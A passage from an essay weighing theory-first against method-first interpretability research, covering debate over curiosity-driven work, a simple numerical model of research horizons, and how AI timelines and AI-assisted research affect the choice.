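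Psychology also offers a warning to people who want theory first. *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?* asks whether researchers can build a sound theory from findings that may be false. Interpretability carries the same risk. A theorist who relied on the swap experiments to explain how Llama learned to carry a digit in addition would probably have explained something the model doesn't do. Checking the findings is also foundational work, and it has to come before building a theory of them.

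### Discoveries without a plan

One commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected to its emphasis on choosing projects by their likely impact. The commenter argued that open-ended curiosity often leads to the most important discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to predict. The commenter gave the example of Newton, who could not have foreseen how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. A rule that work must prove useful within ten years might have stopped him from trying. The commenter feared that researchers who reason this way may give up on a deep understanding of intelligence before they know what it could offer.

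Newton's example also shows the difficulty with the argument. He spent years on alchemy, which led nowhere, and he couldn't tell from his curiosity which of the two subjects would succeed. We also remember the curious people who made great discoveries much better than those who didn't. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. A third pointed out that curiosity had helped create the dangers of AI, so it isn't a reliable guide to what is beneficial.

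Nanda's team anticipated the objection, and its answer is about what one more researcher should do, not what the whole field should do. Many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the team expects the field to do more of it than its value justifies. It thinks one more pragmatist would probably add more than one more curiosity-driven researcher. It also says the hard part is working out which ideas deserve years of persistence. The answer is reasonable if the team is right about what researchers currently do, but it relies on the team's impression of the field. The conference survey can't confirm that impression, because it recorded what papers claimed to contribute, not why researchers chose their subjects.

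The case for curiosity supports Gao more than it supports Moshkovitz and colleagues, because they want a researcher to specify a use and a user, and Newton could not have done that either.

### A simple model of the deadline

Nanda's team also argues that if very capable AI arrives fairly soon, research that is slow to produce results may produce them too late. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that neglecting foundations is short-sighted, because good ones could bring larger and more lasting advances than a series of small improvements to methods. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what each side has to assume.

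Suppose that building methods produces one unit of useful work a year, and that only work done in the next H years counts. Method-first research then produces H units. Theory-first research produces nothing for T years. After that, it multiplies the yearly output by k with probability p, and otherwise leaves it at 1. On average, theory first wins if

(1 + p(k − 1))(H − T) > H

With T = 3, k = 5 and p = 0.25, the first bracket equals 2, so the condition is 2(H − 3) > H, and H must exceed 6 years. If p(k − 1) is positive, the general condition is

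H > T × (1 + 1/(p(k − 1)))

| Assumptions | Years needed for theory first to win |
|---|---|
| T = 3, k = 5, p = 0.25 | more than 6 |
| The same, but a 10% chance of success | more than 10.5 |
| The same, but a 50% chance of success | more than 4.5 |
| The same, but output only doubles | more than 15 |
| The same, but the work takes 1 year | more than 2 |
| The same, but the work takes 10 years | more than 20 |

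The last two rows matter most because "foundations" can refer to projects that take very different amounts of time. A team might agree on a definition and a test for one kind of explanation within a year. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to solve their list of open problems, including the formal definition of features, over the next decade. Someone who expects dangerous systems in five years could consistently support the first project but not the second.

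Theory-first research can also be riskier, even when its average output is higher. With a horizon of ten years and the original numbers, method-first research produces 10 units and theory-first research averages 14. But theory-first research has a three-in-four chance of producing only 7 units and a one-in-four chance of producing 35. A funder who supports many projects may accept those odds more easily than a safety team that has one chance.

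### How long the horizon might be

Forecasts of AI progress are hard to turn into a value for H because they can concern quite different events. One forecast might extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If this length doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold during the three years set aside for theory in the model, from one day of a person's work to about two years.

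Another forecast might be about when AI systems will outperform nearly all professionals at their jobs. Someone who expects this to take more than 20 years might conclude that, in the model, putting theory first has enough time to come out ahead, even if the theory takes ten years.

Two such forecasts could both be right, even if they seemed to call for opposite choices. Neither gives exactly the period H in the model, which ends when further research can no longer affect how people inspect a dangerous system. That could happen well before AI can do every job, for example if developers settle on their safety methods early.

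### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the whole field follows one order of work, although people can pursue theory and methods at once. Suppose a tenth of researchers work on theory while the rest build methods, and the theory still takes three years. The field then loses only 0.3 units of work in that time, and theory increases its total output on average if the horizon exceeds 3.3 years instead of 6. But if the smaller group needs 30 years, the horizon has to exceed 33. The case for starting with theory therefore depends heavily on whether theory needs many people or a few good ones.

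It also ignores changes in how developers build AI. Suppose the horizon is five years and a new architecture makes all earlier methods useless after four. Method-first research then has only the last year's work to show, or 1 unit, while theory-first research produces an average of 2 units in that year if the theory still applies. Gao's hope that understanding will carry over therefore matters even with a short deadline. Nanda's team doubts that anyone can easily predict what will carry over, and suggests favouring subjects that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as how networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

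AI systems that write proofs and run experiments could strengthen or weaken the case for starting with theory. If they made all research twice as fast from now on, three years of theory would take 18 months, and the horizon needed for theory first to break even would fall from 6 years to 3. But if they will become much better at theory later, it may be better to wait. With a ten-year horizon, starting the theory now produces an average of 14 units. Building methods for three years and then having AI systems complete the theory in three months would produce 16.5. If the AI systems could not complete it and people then spent three years on the theory, the total would be 11. Waiting is better only if the chance that the AI systems succeed is above about 55%.

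Simon and colleagues argue against waiting for AI to understand itself. They say that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI systems than from AI systems alone. They also argue that people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust those systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can understand would help with this oversight. Even if the prediction about breakthroughs is wrong, the argument about oversight would still apply.

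Cheaper research would also help some kinds of foundational work more than others. A computer can check a formal proof that an AI system has written, so there could be many more proofs about methods. But to find out whether an explanation helps doctors treat patients, researchers would still have to recruit doctors and wait for the results.
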